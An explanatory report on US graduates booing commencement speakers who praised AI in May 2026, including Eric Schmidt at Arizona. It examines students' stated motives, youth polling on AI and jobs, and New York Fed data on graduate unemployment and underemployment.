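# The job-market fears behind the booing of AI speakers at US graduations in May 2026

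## What happened at the graduation ceremonies?

In May 2026, graduates at several American colleges booed commencement speakers who praised artificial intelligence (AI). Colleges usually invite a prominent or successful person to speak at commencement, the graduation ceremony. The best known of the speakers booed that month was Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011. Graduates booed him through much of his address at the University of Arizona. Students and reporters attributed the booing largely to fears about jobs.

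AI chatbots were available for most of these graduates' time in college. ChatGPT, which introduced much of the public to AI, came out in 2022, when many of them were just starting, according to *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026), an NPR story from Michigan Public.

### Florida, Tennessee and Wisconsin, May 8 and 9

The first incident to draw wide attention took place at the University of Central Florida on May 8. Gloria Caulfield, a vice president at the Orlando property developer Tavistock, was addressing graduates in arts and humanities and in communication and media. According to 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’*, Caulfield said that change can be daunting and then called the rise of AI "the next industrial revolution." The crowd murmured, and when she paused, the murmurs became boos. Caulfield turned around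 with her hands out, asked what had happened, and then told the graduates, "Okay, I struck a chord. May I finish?" Someone yelled, "AI SUCKS!"

The crowd's later reactions are better evidence of its mood than the first boos. Caulfield went on to say that only a few years ago AI had not been a factor in people's lives, and the graduates cheered. When she said that they now held its capabilities in the palm of their hand, they jeered again. The Associated Press report *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026) describes both reactions. Since the graduates cheered and jeered the same speaker within a few seconds, they were probably reacting to AI and not to her. The booing also doesn't seem to have been organized by a few people. In The Star's *Graduates boo commencement speech about AI* (2026), a graduate named Tyson recalled that no one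 person had really started it: "It was just sort of like a collective, 'This sucks.'"

Scott Borchetta, who runs Big Machine Records and discovered the singer Taylor Swift in 2005, spoke at Middle Tennessee State University the next day. FOX 10 Phoenix's *CEO defends AI after graduates boo commencement speech* (2026) confirms the date. The radio station 92.9 NIN described parts of the address as "tough love," including his remark that some of what the students had learned early in college might already be obsolete. He said streaming had rewritten the economics of the music business, social media had rewritten how listeners discover music, and "AI is rewriting production as we sit here." The boos started at the mention of AI. "I know it. Deal with it," Borchetta replied. As the noise went on, he told the graduates to do something about it, since AI was a tool and they could make it work for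 them. Axios' *The new college graduation ritual* also quotes him as saying, "You can hear me now or pay me later." Some of the graduates were about to enter the entertainment business, so he was describing a change to their own trade.

Also on May 9, Chris Duffey, who works on AI at the software company Adobe, gave the undergraduate address at Marquette University in Milwaukee. The university had announced its choice months before the ceremony, and students had petitioned for someone else. A senior told the student newspaper, the Marquette Wire, that picking "a leader in AI" felt like a slap in the face. The protest at the ceremony seemed small on the livestream. Dave Lee, a Bloomberg columnist whose piece ran in The Royal Gazette as *AI the unwanted guest at graduation ceremonies* (2026), heard "some mild booing" as Duffey began to speak and saw one student give two thumbs down. Sami Wargo,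 who was graduating that day, told Hollingsworth and Gecker that she had joined the students around her in booing.

If the Marquette boos began when Duffey started speaking, no particular claim about AI can have set them off. The university's communications director told Lee that the speech was not about AI but about the broader application of intelligence and insight. The extracts in Marquette University's *Highlights from Marquette’s 2026 Commencement ceremonies* (2026) fit that description and do not mention AI by name, though the university chose them. In them, Duffey compares the present with the age of the printing press, when Jesuit education took shape, and tells the graduates that Marquette has already prepared them for a future that will keep changing. Marquette therefore still belongs among the protests, but the students were objecting to Duffey's work and to the college's decision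 to honor it.

### Two ceremonies in Arizona, May 15

The following Friday brought two more incidents, a few hours and about a hundred miles apart.

In the afternoon, Glendale Community College, just outside Phoenix, used an AI system to read out its graduates' names. Each graduate scanned a card for the system. Soon the names over the loudspeakers and on the big screen stopped matching the people on the stage, one graduate told the Arizona Daily Star (2026). Nearly an hour in, the college halted the ceremony. Six minutes later its president, Tiffany Hernandez, told the crowd from the podium, "We're using a new AI system as our reader." The crowd booed. Hernandez called it a lesson learned and said that graduates who had missed their names could not cross the stage again, and the booing continued. A few minutes later the college had a person read the names after all, but some families were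 already leaving.

Reports differ on the scale of the failure. The Arizona Daily Star wrote that the system mixed up or skipped hundreds of names, while the Phoenix New Times wrote that dozens of names went uncalled and that the trouble affected about a hundred graduates. The college district referred only to "some graduate names," apologized, and declined to identify the vendor. Glendale differs from the other cases because nobody there was giving a speech in favor of AI, and a crowd would probably have booed a human announcer who made the same mistakes. The episode still spread online alongside the booed speeches, and many news roundups grouped them together.

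Schmidt spoke that evening in Tucson. The University of Arizona's advance notice (2026) gave the time as Friday, May 15, at 7:30 p.m., and its later account, *Thousands celebrate the newest graduating class at U of A's 162nd Commencement* (2026), confirms it. Some outlets have the day wrong, including SiliconANGLE, whose *Eric Schmidt booed during commencement speech over AI remarks* (2026) put the speech on Sunday. The university conferred about 10,000 degrees at the ceremony, which seems to be the source of the often-cited figure of 10,000 graduates, but not everyone who received a degree was necessarily in the stadium.

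Axios' *Grads boo AI at commencement ceremonies* (2026) reported that the booing began as soon as Schmidt took the stage and grew louder at every mention of AI. Some student groups had opposed the invitation because of sexual assault allegations that a former partner, Michelle Ritter, made in a lawsuit; Schmidt denies them, and a judge has sent the dispute to arbitration, according to Fox Business' *Eric Schmidt met with boos during University of Arizona commencement speech*. PC Gamer's *'I understand that fear'* (2026), citing Business Insider, added that some of those present had planned to boo because of the allegations. Arizona is the most famous case, but it is harder to interpret than Central Florida because only the louder booing at each mention of AI clearly suggests hostility to AI.

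The clips show a few sentences of a long speech whose argument is less breezy than they suggest. The university published the full text on the same web page as its president's opening remarks, Garimella's *President's 2026 Commencement Welcome* (2026). Schmidt began with 1982, when he finished his doctorate and Time magazine gave its person-of-the-year title to the personal computer. He said his generation of engineers had believed that connecting people to each other and to the world's information would be an unambiguous good. Instead, he said, the same tools had isolated people, rewarded outrage and coarsened public life. Nobody had planned this, "but it happened." He used that history to introduce AI, whose "architects" Time had honored in December 2025 and which he expected to bring a larger and faster change than the computer did.

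He then turned to the graduates' fears, among them that "the jobs are evaporating," that the climate was breaking, and that they were inheriting a mess they had not made. "I understand that fear. It's rational," he said, adding that social media algorithms amplify it because fear gets clicks. He argued that people who talk as if the future were already settled give up their power over it, and that people build the future in laboratories, startups, classrooms and legislatures. He said AI would shape the world whatever the graduates did, so "the question is whether you will help shape artificial intelligence." He admitted that no one yet knew what the transition would look like. He asked the graduates to join the people making the decisions and to bring their values with them: freedom, open debate, equality, respect for opponents, and a welcome for immigrants.

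Schmidt then turned to his hopes for AI, saying it was speeding up research on medicines and on materials for clean energy and would "touch everything else as well." He said a graduate could now build a company's website overnight, have a personal tutor in any language, or assemble a team of AI agents to do the parts of a project that one person could not. (An AI agent uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, while a chatbot only answers questions.) He compared the moment to being offered a seat on a rocket ship, which a sensible person accepts without asking which seat, and said, "Graduates, the rocket ship is here." He closed by advising graduates to say yes, work in teams, fail quickly and bet on themselves. He also told them that "AI is not taking the future from you" and that people would still supply the judgment and the conscience.

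PC Gamer reported a rumble from the crowd during the passage about the 1980s, a burst of jeering at the mention of the Time award, and more when the speaker said that AI would reach every profession and every relationship. He responded to that jeering with "I can hear you." He also had to pause when he first used the word "fear." By PC Gamer's account, the loudest boos of the evening came when he said that AI would become part of how work is done whatever path a graduate chose, which was the speech's most direct statement about the graduates' working lives.

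Schmidt acknowledged the fear about jobs and granted that it was rational, but he never said whether he thought jobs were disappearing or what would happen to people looking for their first one. His answer was about who will steer the technology, so a graduate worried about getting hired in June could agree with all of it and still be just as worried.

### Speakers whom graduates did not boo

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, addressed graduates of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on the same weekend as the Florida and Tennessee speeches. His message was close to Schmidt's. He said AI would change every industry and be a net positive, and that "the answer is not to fear the future." He told the graduates that AI probably would not replace them, but "someone using AI better than you might." Axios reported no audible pushback, and Lee wrote in The Royal Gazette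 that the graduates cheered loudly when Huang said AI had started at their university.

Lee attributes the different reactions to money. He noted that the typical Carnegie Mellon graduate earns more than $100,000 in the early years of a career and a Central Florida graduate about half that, so the two groups hearing the same advice have very different margins for error. This is plausible, but it rests on two universities that also differ in other ways. Huang flattered a school with a long history in computer science, while Caulfield spoke to arts and communication students, many of them headed for writing, design and media work. Either difference could explain the contrast, even if salaries played no part. The comparison does show that praising AI was not enough by itself to make every class of 2026 boo.

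Speakers who took the graduates' side against the technology won applause. On May 1, a week before the Florida speech, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak was applauded at Grand Valley State University in Michigan for telling the class that they all had AI, meaning "actual intelligence." Nautilus' *Finally a Commencement Speech That Gets AI Right* (2026) held the line up as a model. At Harvard's Class Day, the comedian Ronny Chieng went much further, telling students that their generation's mission was to "destroy AI," not to master it. *Ronny Chieng says what everyone's thinking about AI at Harvard* (General, 2026) reported loud applause. Silicon Valley recruits heavily from that class, but good prospects there evidently did not stop the students from enjoying an attack on its products, which counts a little against Lee's theory.

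A later protest, at Stanford University on June 14, is often grouped with the May incidents but had a mostly different cause. Scores of graduates stood, booed and walked out as Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, came on stage. They were mainly protesting Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google CEO booed at Stanford commencement over Israel contract*. Some chanted "free, free Palestine" as they left, while the vast majority of the class stayed seated. Pichai barely discussed AI. He joked that people had been advising him on what not to say, and hinted that it was the last two letters of his surname.

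### How common the booing was

Only a few cases are firmly documented. On May 20, AllSides' *College Students 'Boo' Graduation Speeches Mentioning AI* (2026) counted at least three speeches, at Central Florida, Middle Tennessee and Arizona, that graduates booed after the speaker mentioned AI. Marquette was a fourth case, smaller in scale and with a somewhat different cause. Glendale could be considered a fifth, depending on whether a malfunction is included.

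For comparison, *Scaring college kids about AI coming for their jobs* (Schlott, 2026), a New York Post column from June 9, roughly tallied at least 25 graduating classes that had heard a speech about AI, some of which booed praise of it while others cheered criticism. Dividing three by 25 to estimate that about one speech in eight went badly would mean very little, because Schlott's figure is a minimum, mixes admirers of AI with its critics, and comes from a columnist's search rather than a survey. Reporters might never have heard about booing at a small college with no livestream.

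Still, someone who knew the season only from viral clips, or from headlines about choruses of boos across the country, would probably overestimate how often speakers were booed. Most of the speeches on Schlott's list produced no widely reported booing, and a clip of a loud moment does not show what share of the crowd was booing. The incidents show that in at least three places a large and audible part of the audience objected to hearing AI praised, but they do not show what graduates in general thought, for which polls are a better guide.

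### Some terms from the labor market

Whether the graduates were right to worry is a question about employment data, which uses several ordinary terms in narrow senses. In figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, a *recent graduate* is someone aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Other researchers use different age ranges. The *unemployment rate* is the share of people working or actively looking for work who have no job, so it excludes graduates who go straight to law school without looking for a job and those who have given up searching. *Underemployment* is the share of employed graduates whose job does not typically require a degree. A history graduate who waits tables full time is underemployed even if the job pays well, because the rate does not directly measure pay or hours.

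An *entry-level job* is one open to people with little or no experience in the field. *AI exposure* is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could do or help with. Employers can keep hiring as before for an occupation with high exposure, so high exposure does not mean that AI has replaced anyone.

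## Why did graduates say they booed, and how many share their fears?

Sami Wargo, who booed at Marquette, and Houda Eletr, who booed at Central Florida, both told reporters why. Wargo talked about jobs, while Eletr's published statement attacked the speech as corporate advertising and did not mention jobs. Most of the other students reporters quoted either had not booed or did not say whether they had. Their remarks show why a graduate might have wanted to boo, but are weaker evidence of why the crowds did.

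### Jobs, degrees and rules against AI

Wargo, 21, majored in digital media and minored in advertising. She told Hollingsworth and Gecker that having an AI expert as the speaker was "a little bit tone deaf" when AI was a growing threat to her class's jobs. She had applied for about 30 jobs without getting one. Many of the job descriptions called for someone who could "collaborate with AI," and she said she didn't know what that meant. Most of her classes had banned her from using AI.

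Wargo complained that AI may leave fewer openings and that her college kept her from practicing something employers now ask for. The second complaint would be fair even if AI had not eliminated any jobs. She did not claim that AI was the reason she missed out on any particular job, and 30 applications without an offer would not show that it was, since people fail to get jobs for many other reasons.

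At Central Florida, students worried about particular fields, including creative work. Madison Fuentes, a new creative writing graduate, asked of Caulfield's speech, "Why say that in a room full of creatives?" In News 6's *What made UCF graduates boo a commencement speaker talking AI?* (2026), Fuentes said that students accepted that AI existed but were struggling with the fact that "it's taking away job opportunities from us." The station did not report whether Fuentes had booed. FOX 35's *UCF graduates boo commencement speaker over AI remarks* paraphrased other, unnamed students as saying that AI could also lower wages in creative work and make crowded fields harder to enter.

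Two students who were not at any of the booed ceremonies gave NPR similar reasons, in a story that Michigan Public republished. Kareen Gill, a political science graduate of American University, had noticed fewer internships and entry-level jobs, such as answering phones, and blamed AI. Maggie Simmons, an aspiring pediatrician about to graduate from the University of Denver, said her gut reaction was that she would have booed too. She thought a graduation should celebrate the graduates' brains, not a technology that was going to take their jobs, "especially without regulation." Both also had objections unrelated to jobs. Simmons worried that AI was harming the planet and Black and minority communities, and Gill mentioned the environment and billionaires getting richer.

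Almost none of these students said explicitly that AI had devalued their degrees. Gill came closest, objecting to AI "messing with the jobs" that she and her classmates had worked for four years to qualify for. Kevin Brown, president of Asbury University in Kentucky, made the full argument in *The changing narrative of higher education in an AI era* (Brown, 2026). He suggested that the booing may have had less to do with jobs than with what people think college is for. He argued that colleges have long presented a degree as a purchase that pays for itself in higher wages, and that speakers who had benefited from that arrangement were now, in effect, telling graduates it was out of date and asking them to be enthusiastic about the change. Brown wants colleges to talk more about wisdom, character and citizenship.

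Brown may be right about what colleges should say, but his explanation differs less from the one about jobs than he suggests. When he says a degree has lost its value, he means it no longer gets its holder a well-paid job, so a graduate who booed for his reason would also have been booing about work. He also quotes no graduate who explained the booing his way.

Olivia Malone, a 22-year-old at Arizona who is bound for law school, had different reasons. She called Schmidt's address "incredibly disrespectful" and told Hollingsworth and Gecker that the university had chosen a champion of AI as its speaker even though "we as students are discouraged from using it and penalized for using it." Their article is largely about career anxiety, but none of the remarks they quote from Malone concerns jobs.

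### Speeches that sounded like advertisements

Malone also said the speech felt like "the longest Gemini ad ever," referring to Google's AI model. Eletr made the same complaint at Central Florida, calling Caulfield a "corporate mouthpiece" and the ceremony "unskippable, tone-deaf, ad-like." Greenberg, who published the statement in Orlando Weekly, counted about three minutes on the future of AI in the 11-minute speech. Eletr was at least as angry about the rest of the speech, especially its praise of business leaders such as Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, in front of a class of artists and communicators. Eletr has written for Orlando Weekly and once interned there, so was probably easier for the paper to find and readier to comment than most people in the arena.

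Dillon Delaney, who was graduating in digital media with a minor in computer science, did not boo but understood why others did. He told the Orlando Sentinel, in a story the Miami Herald ran as *UCF graduates boo ‘tone deaf’ speaker who praised AI*, that the speech was "word salad, empty platitudes" and had nothing to do with him. He thought a real estate executive was a poor match for those graduates, and he saw a widening gap between how executives and ordinary people feel about AI.

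Knight News, which covers the university, reported that Caulfield's speech went smoothly through a long passage on Bezos's career and some praise for the arts, and that the boos came with her remarks on AI. If the students had only been tired of hearing a company executive praise other executives, they could have booed earlier. Resentment of corporate speeches may well have made the boos louder, but on this evidence the students would not have booed without the remarks on AI. The complaint about advertising also fits Schmidt better than Caulfield, since he used to run Google, which makes Gemini, and she works for a property developer.

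Reporters tended to attribute the boos to job fears, sometimes more than their own interviews supported. The Orlando Sentinel described the boos as a sign of young people's dislike of AI's "encroachment into the workforce," although Delaney, the only graduate it quoted, complained about other things. News 6 cited "job concerns" in its headline, and Fuentes did give that reason. The station also ran an Instagram poll in which about 88 percent of respondents wanted to "get it out of here" and 12 percent supported AI. Anyone who followed the station could answer, and the results don't show why respondents disliked AI.

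Teachers were also guessing at the reasons, though they work more closely with students. *Why New College Graduates Keep Booing AI Boosterism and Inevitability Rhetoric* (2026), an essay on the newsletter academiclabor by someone who has taught for 20 years, attributes the booing to a poor job market and the class divide between wealthy older executives and people starting out. The author writes, "I would also boo." The essay is more useful for its account of the author's students, who talk about environmental damage, racial and gender bias in algorithms, software that sorts job applicants, and colleges that keep changing their minds about AI. This is one teacher's impression, and none of those students is on record as having booed anyone.

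Fear about jobs was therefore a real motive for some graduates and probably a common one, but the interviews can't show that it was the main one. The students spoke afterward, in some cases when clips of the booing had already spread widely, and reporters tend to quote people who can give a clear reason. People in a crowd can boo without one. Wargo joined in with the students around her, and some of them may have been joining in with others.

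### The campaign against Schmidt at Arizona

Students at Arizona were organizing against Schmidt more than two weeks before he mentioned AI at their graduation. According to the Arizona Daily Star, one student group sent out a petition for his removal on April 28. It had 850 signatures about a week later and more than 1,260 two days before the ceremony. The groups held a press conference on May 4. They planned to hand out flyers at the stadium and asked attendees to turn their backs when Schmidt came on "and/or boo."

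Their main reason was the sexual assault allegations in Michelle Ritter's lawsuit, which Schmidt's lawyer, Patricia Glaser, called "false and defamatory." The ruling that sent the case to arbitration was based on the date of a settlement Ritter and Schmidt had signed and did not decide whether the allegations were true. The petition, *Immediate Removal of Eric Schmidt as the UA 2026 Commencement Speaker*, argues that inviting him sent "a distressing message to survivors" of sexual assault. A university spokesman replied that Arizona had invited Schmidt for his leadership in technology and science, but did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the university had considered the lawsuit.

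The petition also cites the Epstein files, the Justice Department's released investigative records on the late financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It describes Schmidt as a frequent invitee to Epstein's island, but the evidence of any real connection is thin. The Daily Wildcat, the student newspaper, found that the two men had exchanged emails and that Schmidt had been invited to many dinners and parties, though it was unclear how many he attended. The Arizona Daily Star, citing national reports, wrote that the files show little or no direct interaction and that Schmidt reportedly declined a dinner at Epstein's house in 2013. His spokesman, Matthew Hiltzik, said in an Associated Press story in The Denver Gazette that Schmidt had "nothing to do with him." Being named in the files does not imply wrongdoing. The files still contributed to the noise in the stadium, where Malone recalled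 people sitting nearby yelling, "Epstein files! Epstein files!"

AI was also an issue in this campaign, but not because of jobs. Audrey Zelinka, a member of Students for Socialism who was finishing a master's degree in public health, told the Arizona Daily Star that the group already disagreed with Google over its AI policies and its work for the US military. Zelinka said students and faculty then looked further and found the lawsuit and the mentions in the files.

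Boos over the allegations can't be cleanly separated from boos over AI. The boos that met Schmidt as he came on stage fit the groups' plan, and the louder ones at each mention of AI fit a dislike of AI. But a student who had come to protest the allegations could also have booed the lines about AI, which were obvious moments to do so, especially once others had started. The petition doesn't show how large the organized group was either, because anyone could sign it and a signer might have stayed home.

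The crowds at Central Florida and Middle Tennessee had no petition or flyer stating their reasons, so their motives are harder to establish than those of organized protesters. At Stanford, about 200 students walked out, according to WFMD's *Stanford University graduates protest Google CEO speech, triggering mass walkout* (2026), and the Palestinian flags they waved made their cause clear.

### What the polls asked

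Surveys are a better guide than interviews to how many young people share the fear about jobs, because pollsters try to reach a cross-section, not just those who want to talk. The most detailed is from the Institute of Politics (IOP) at Harvard, which surveys Americans aged 18 to 29 twice a year. Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025) gives the full wording and results for November 2025, six months before the speeches. The figures below for a Quinnipiac University poll and an Axios Harris poll, both from spring 2026, are those that NPR and Axios reported. The last row is from the next edition of the Harvard survey, Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026), and concerns jobs without mentioning AI.

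| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard IOP, November 3–7, 2025 | 2,040 people aged 18–29 | How much of a threat AI is to your job prospects | 26% major threat, 33% minor threat |
| Harvard IOP, November 3–7, 2025 | The same people | Whether advances in AI will create more opportunities for you or take more away | 44% take away, 14% create |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Generation Z, within a poll of Americans of all ages | Whether AI will decrease job opportunities | 81% decrease |
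| Axios Harris, May 2026 | Generation Z, within a poll of all generations | Whether AI will harm job opportunities and wages for people like you | 42% harm |
| Harvard IOP, March 26–April 3, 2026 | 342 students at four-year colleges | How easy or difficult it will be for your class to find permanent jobs, given the economy | 70% difficult, 25% easy |

Differences in the questions probably explain most of the spread, from 42 to 81 percent, in polls of young people's opinion of AI taken within a few months of each other.

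The Harvard survey shows how much wording matters, because the same people answered both of its questions in the same week. Fifty-nine percent saw AI as a major or minor threat to their job prospects, the figure in the institute's summary, *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), but only 26 percent saw it as a major threat. On the other question, 44 percent said AI will take away more opportunities than it creates. These answers are consistent, because someone who expects AI to close off a few jobs and open up a few others could reasonably call it a minor threat and predict no change overall.

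Quinnipiac's 81 percent is about job opportunities in general. A new nurse could agree that AI will reduce them and still feel safe in her own job. The Axios Harris question was about people like the respondent, and it also covered wages. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the highest figure and the lowest.

On the Harvard question about opportunities, 17 percent expected no change and 23 percent didn't know. Among those who expected a change, about three quarters expected to lose opportunities, which is not far from Quinnipiac's result. To estimate the share of young adults who think AI will take more from them personally than it gives them, I would use 44 percent.

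In the Harvard summary, 49 percent of college graduates expected AI to take away more opportunities, compared with 45 percent of current college students and 42 percent of people with neither a degree nor a place in college. But graduates were also the most likely to expect more opportunities, at 18 percent, so they seem to have had firmer opinions in both directions. Women were more pessimistic than men (48 percent to 40) and Democrats more than Republicans (52 percent to 37). Young adults also worried about the work itself. Forty-one percent thought AI would make work less meaningful and 14 percent thought it would make work more meaningful, which may help explain the reaction in a room of writers and artists.

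Two polls produced figures of about 70 percent, but on different questions. Hollingsworth and Gecker, citing the 2025 Harvard poll, reported that about 70 percent of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. In the spring 2026 survey, 70 percent of students at four-year colleges expected their class to have difficulty finding permanent jobs. That question was about the economy, and the pollsters did not repeat their questions on AI and work. The spring figure is based on 342 respondents, so its margin of error is wide, roughly seven points either way. Still, it shows that a student could be worried about finding work without having AI in mind. So does a Gallup finding, cited by Axios, that only 43 percent of Americans aged 15 to 34 thought it was a good time to find a job, compared with 64 percent of those 55 and older.

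Many older people were worried about AI too, though Gill's remark that they were not in her generation's shoes may be true for someone looking for a first job. In the Axios Harris poll, 39 percent of Generation X and 37 percent of baby boomers expected AI to harm jobs and wages for people like them, only a few points below Generation Z. Millennials were the least worried, at 33 percent. The Orlando Sentinel's story also cites a March survey by the Pew Research Center in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life.

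Many young people agree that AI threatens their prospects when asked, but for most of them it is not the first thing on their minds. When Harvard's pollsters asked young adults in the spring to name the national issue that concerned them most, in their own words, 1 percent said jobs or unemployment, and AI was not among the categories of answers listed. Asked in the fall of 2025 to choose an economic issue for the government to address, 37 percent picked inflation and 10 percent picked jobs. A graduation ceremony is probably a poor test of their usual concerns, because people are especially likely to be thinking about work that day.

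Young people's mood got worse over the rest of the year. For the fall 2026 edition, the Harvard pollsters surveyed 2,024 people between September 30 and October 7. The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026) describes mounting economic anxiety and record-low optimism about the country's future. The share who thought the country was headed in the right direction fell from 13 percent in the spring to 9 percent. Peck and Talev (2026), in *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump*, reported that slightly more young adults now expected to be worse off than their parents than better off. In the spring, the reverse was true. AI can't explain the whole decline, because there was also a war with Iran and prices were a constant complaint.

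None of these pollsters asked about commencement speeches, and most of the young adults in the Harvard samples were not in college. The polls make it plausible that about half of the graduates at any given ceremony expected AI to reduce their opportunities, which is enough people to boo loudly. But the share must have been roughly the same at many of the ceremonies where a speaker praised AI and nobody booed, so fear about jobs can't fully explain why one crowd booed and another did not. The speaker, the subjects the graduates had studied, and whether a few people were willing to start booing must also have mattered.

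### Booing AI and using it

Some commentators found the booing hypocritical, since these students had been using AI all through college. Rogelberg (2026) made this point in the Fortune headline of *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI*, which said that students' hatred of AI had not stopped them from using it to cheat on exams. In a study by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, 57 percent of US college students reported using AI in their coursework weekly and 20 percent daily. Hollingsworth and Gecker wrote that a separate Gallup survey found about half of all Americans aged 14 to 29 using AI daily or weekly. That survey also found more anger about the technology than a year earlier, and less excitement and hopefulness.

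Cheating is harder to measure. Jacob Shelley, who teaches health law at Western University, told Rogelberg he was convinced that many students had cheated with AI on a final exam. About 8 percent of the class had perfect scores on the multiple-choice part, while many students struggled with the essays or wrote about things he had never taught. Shelley teaches in Canada, so his students were not among those who booed. In the US, Princeton's faculty had just voted to give up a 133-year-old honor code and have someone supervise every in-person exam, partly because of AI. That is good evidence that professors believe cheating is common, but it doesn't show what share of students cheat.

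The graduates who booed were hypocrites only if they use AI themselves and were condemning something they do. The surveys don't show that the people who booed use AI. In the surveys, 57 percent of students use AI at least weekly and 45 percent expect it to take opportunities from them, so as few as 2 percent of students could be in both groups. The actual overlap is surely much larger, but some of those who booed loudest may avoid AI on principle. In the Harvard survey of November 2025, 63 percent of young adults said they did not regularly use tools such as ChatGPT.

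The second point fails more clearly, at least for most of the reasons students gave. Wargo objected to what AI might do to her class's jobs. A student can use a chatbot to summarize a reading without welcoming that, just as a person can drive to work without welcoming a highway through the neighborhood. The Harvard respondents drew similar distinctions. Among college students, 63 percent trusted AI to help with assignments at school or work, but among young adults generally, only 25 percent trusted it for medical advice and 18 percent for mental health support.

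Maitraye Das, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who studies how students use AI, offers an explanation of why people keep using something they dislike. The students in her research feared that AI would stunt their critical thinking, but they also feared falling behind classmates who used it. With the job market looking precarious, "the cost of not using it felt higher to them," she told Rogelberg. Each student does better by using AI whatever the others do, yet all of them might prefer a college where nobody used it, so a student can use AI every day and sincerely wish it didn't exist. Das calls the pattern cognitive dissonance, a conflict between what people believe and what they do. She found that some students dealt with it by hiding their use and telling themselves that everyone else was doing the same.

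The charge does have some force against any student who handed in AI-written essays and then booed on behalf of human creativity. That was inconsistent, and being under pressure does not entirely excuse it, though nobody has asked the graduates who booed how they wrote their essays. Gill's account of her generation hints at this inconsistency. She recalled that they were excited at first that a chatbot could write an essay for them, and "now like, we don't want that anymore." But they may just have changed their minds after four years with a new technology, as people are entitled to do.

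Colleges face a similar charge. Shelley pointed out that they have been promoting AI, and Rogelberg gives the example of Arizona State University (not the school where Schmidt spoke), which began working with OpenAI two years earlier on tools for higher education. A college can defend banning AI from an essay, just as a school might ban calculators from one exam and allow them in the next, but only if students get to learn AI in other classes or assignments. Wargo said that most of her classes banned AI, and that after leaving college she found employers asking for it.

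## How hard was it for the class of 2026 to find work?

The class of 2026 entered a job market that was clearly worse for graduates than before the pandemic, but about as bad as the previous few classes had faced. Unemployment among recent graduates fell a little during the year, while a growing share of those with jobs were doing work that doesn't typically require a degree.

### Fewer unemployed graduates, more underemployed ones

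Most of the figures in news reports come from the New York Fed, which calculates them from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to produce the official unemployment rate. The New York Fed's figures exclude anyone enrolled in school, as Poleg explains in *Graduate unemployment*.

In March 2019, 3.6 percent of these graduates were unemployed. By March 2026 the rate was 5.6 percent, according to a media advisory from the New York Fed (2026). The New York Fed put the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at about 5.7 percent and described conditions as "challenging." The rate was 5.6 percent in the second quarter, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a paper on AI and careers. It fell to 5.2 percent in the third quarter, its lowest level in more than a year, a New York news site reported in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026).

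The figures that reporters quoted in May described the start of the year, when most of the class of 2026 was still in college. The third quarter was the first full quarter with the class in the job market. Even then, earlier classes made up most of the group, because the figures cover ages 22 to 27, or about six years of graduates. If the newest class is a sixth of the group, its unemployment rate would have to rise by six percentage points to raise the overall rate by one. The series is therefore better for tracking the market for young graduates over several years than for judging how one class is doing.

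Underemployment rose from 41.5 percent in the first quarter to 42 percent in the second and 42.5 percent in the third, while unemployment fell. To decide which jobs typically need a bachelor's degree, the New York Fed uses a Labor Department questionnaire about the education each occupation requires.

The two rates can't simply be added together, because underemployment is a share of employed graduates only. Of every 1,000 graduates in the labor force in the first quarter, 57 were unemployed and 943 had jobs. Since 41.5 percent of 943 is about 391, that many were in jobs that don't typically require a degree, and the other 552 were in jobs that do. The same calculation for the later quarters gives these results:

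| Quarter of 2026 | Unemployed | In a job that typically needs no degree | In a job that typically needs a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 | 391 | 552 |
| Second | 56 | 396 | 548 |
| Third | 52 | 403 | 545 |

Between the first and third quarters, the number of unemployed graduates per 1,000 fell by five, but the number who were underemployed rose by 12, so the number in jobs that typically need a degree fell by seven. The lower unemployment rate was not much of a recovery. These are small changes for a household survey, and chance may account for some of them. Some unemployed graduates surely gave up and took jobs in shops and restaurants, but these figures don't show that, because the mix of people in the labor force also changed as a new class arrived.

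Underemployment was already this high before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Entrepreneur's *How Today's Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years* described the early 2026 rate as the highest since 2020, so it was at least as high that year. The New York Fed notes that some underemployed graduates use these jobs to gain experience before moving on. But the rate doesn't count graduates whose jobs require a degree but make little use of it. The economics blog Conversable Economist points out that many graduates have long started out as junior office workers who take minutes and set up meetings.

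### How graduates lost their advantage

For decades, recent graduates were less likely to be unemployed than the average worker, despite being younger and less experienced. Workers as a whole had a roughly 30 percent higher risk of unemployment, according to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*. By early 2026, the graduates' risk was about a third higher, with 5.6 percent of them unemployed compared with 4.2 percent of all workers.

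Recent graduates lost their lead over other workers in 2019 and began to fall clearly behind in 2022. Writers disagree about the date mostly because they are describing different stages of this change. The data scientist Randal Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, averaged the gap over 12 months to smooth out short-term swings and found that graduates' advantage disappeared in February 2019 and had not returned. Employ America, a research group, likewise found recent graduates doing worse than other workers shortly before the pandemic and again from early 2021. But the two groups' unemployment rates were nearly identical as recently as 2022, according to Zahn (2026), in *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*. The economist Torsten Slok dates the divergence to around April 2022 (Fortune, 2026).

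Olson concludes that neither AI nor the pandemic can explain the reversal, since it came before both. He is right about how it began, but a different cause could have widened the gap later, and most of the widening happened after 2022. He also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland showing that young graduates' advantage in finding jobs had been shrinking since about 2000, long before the reversal.

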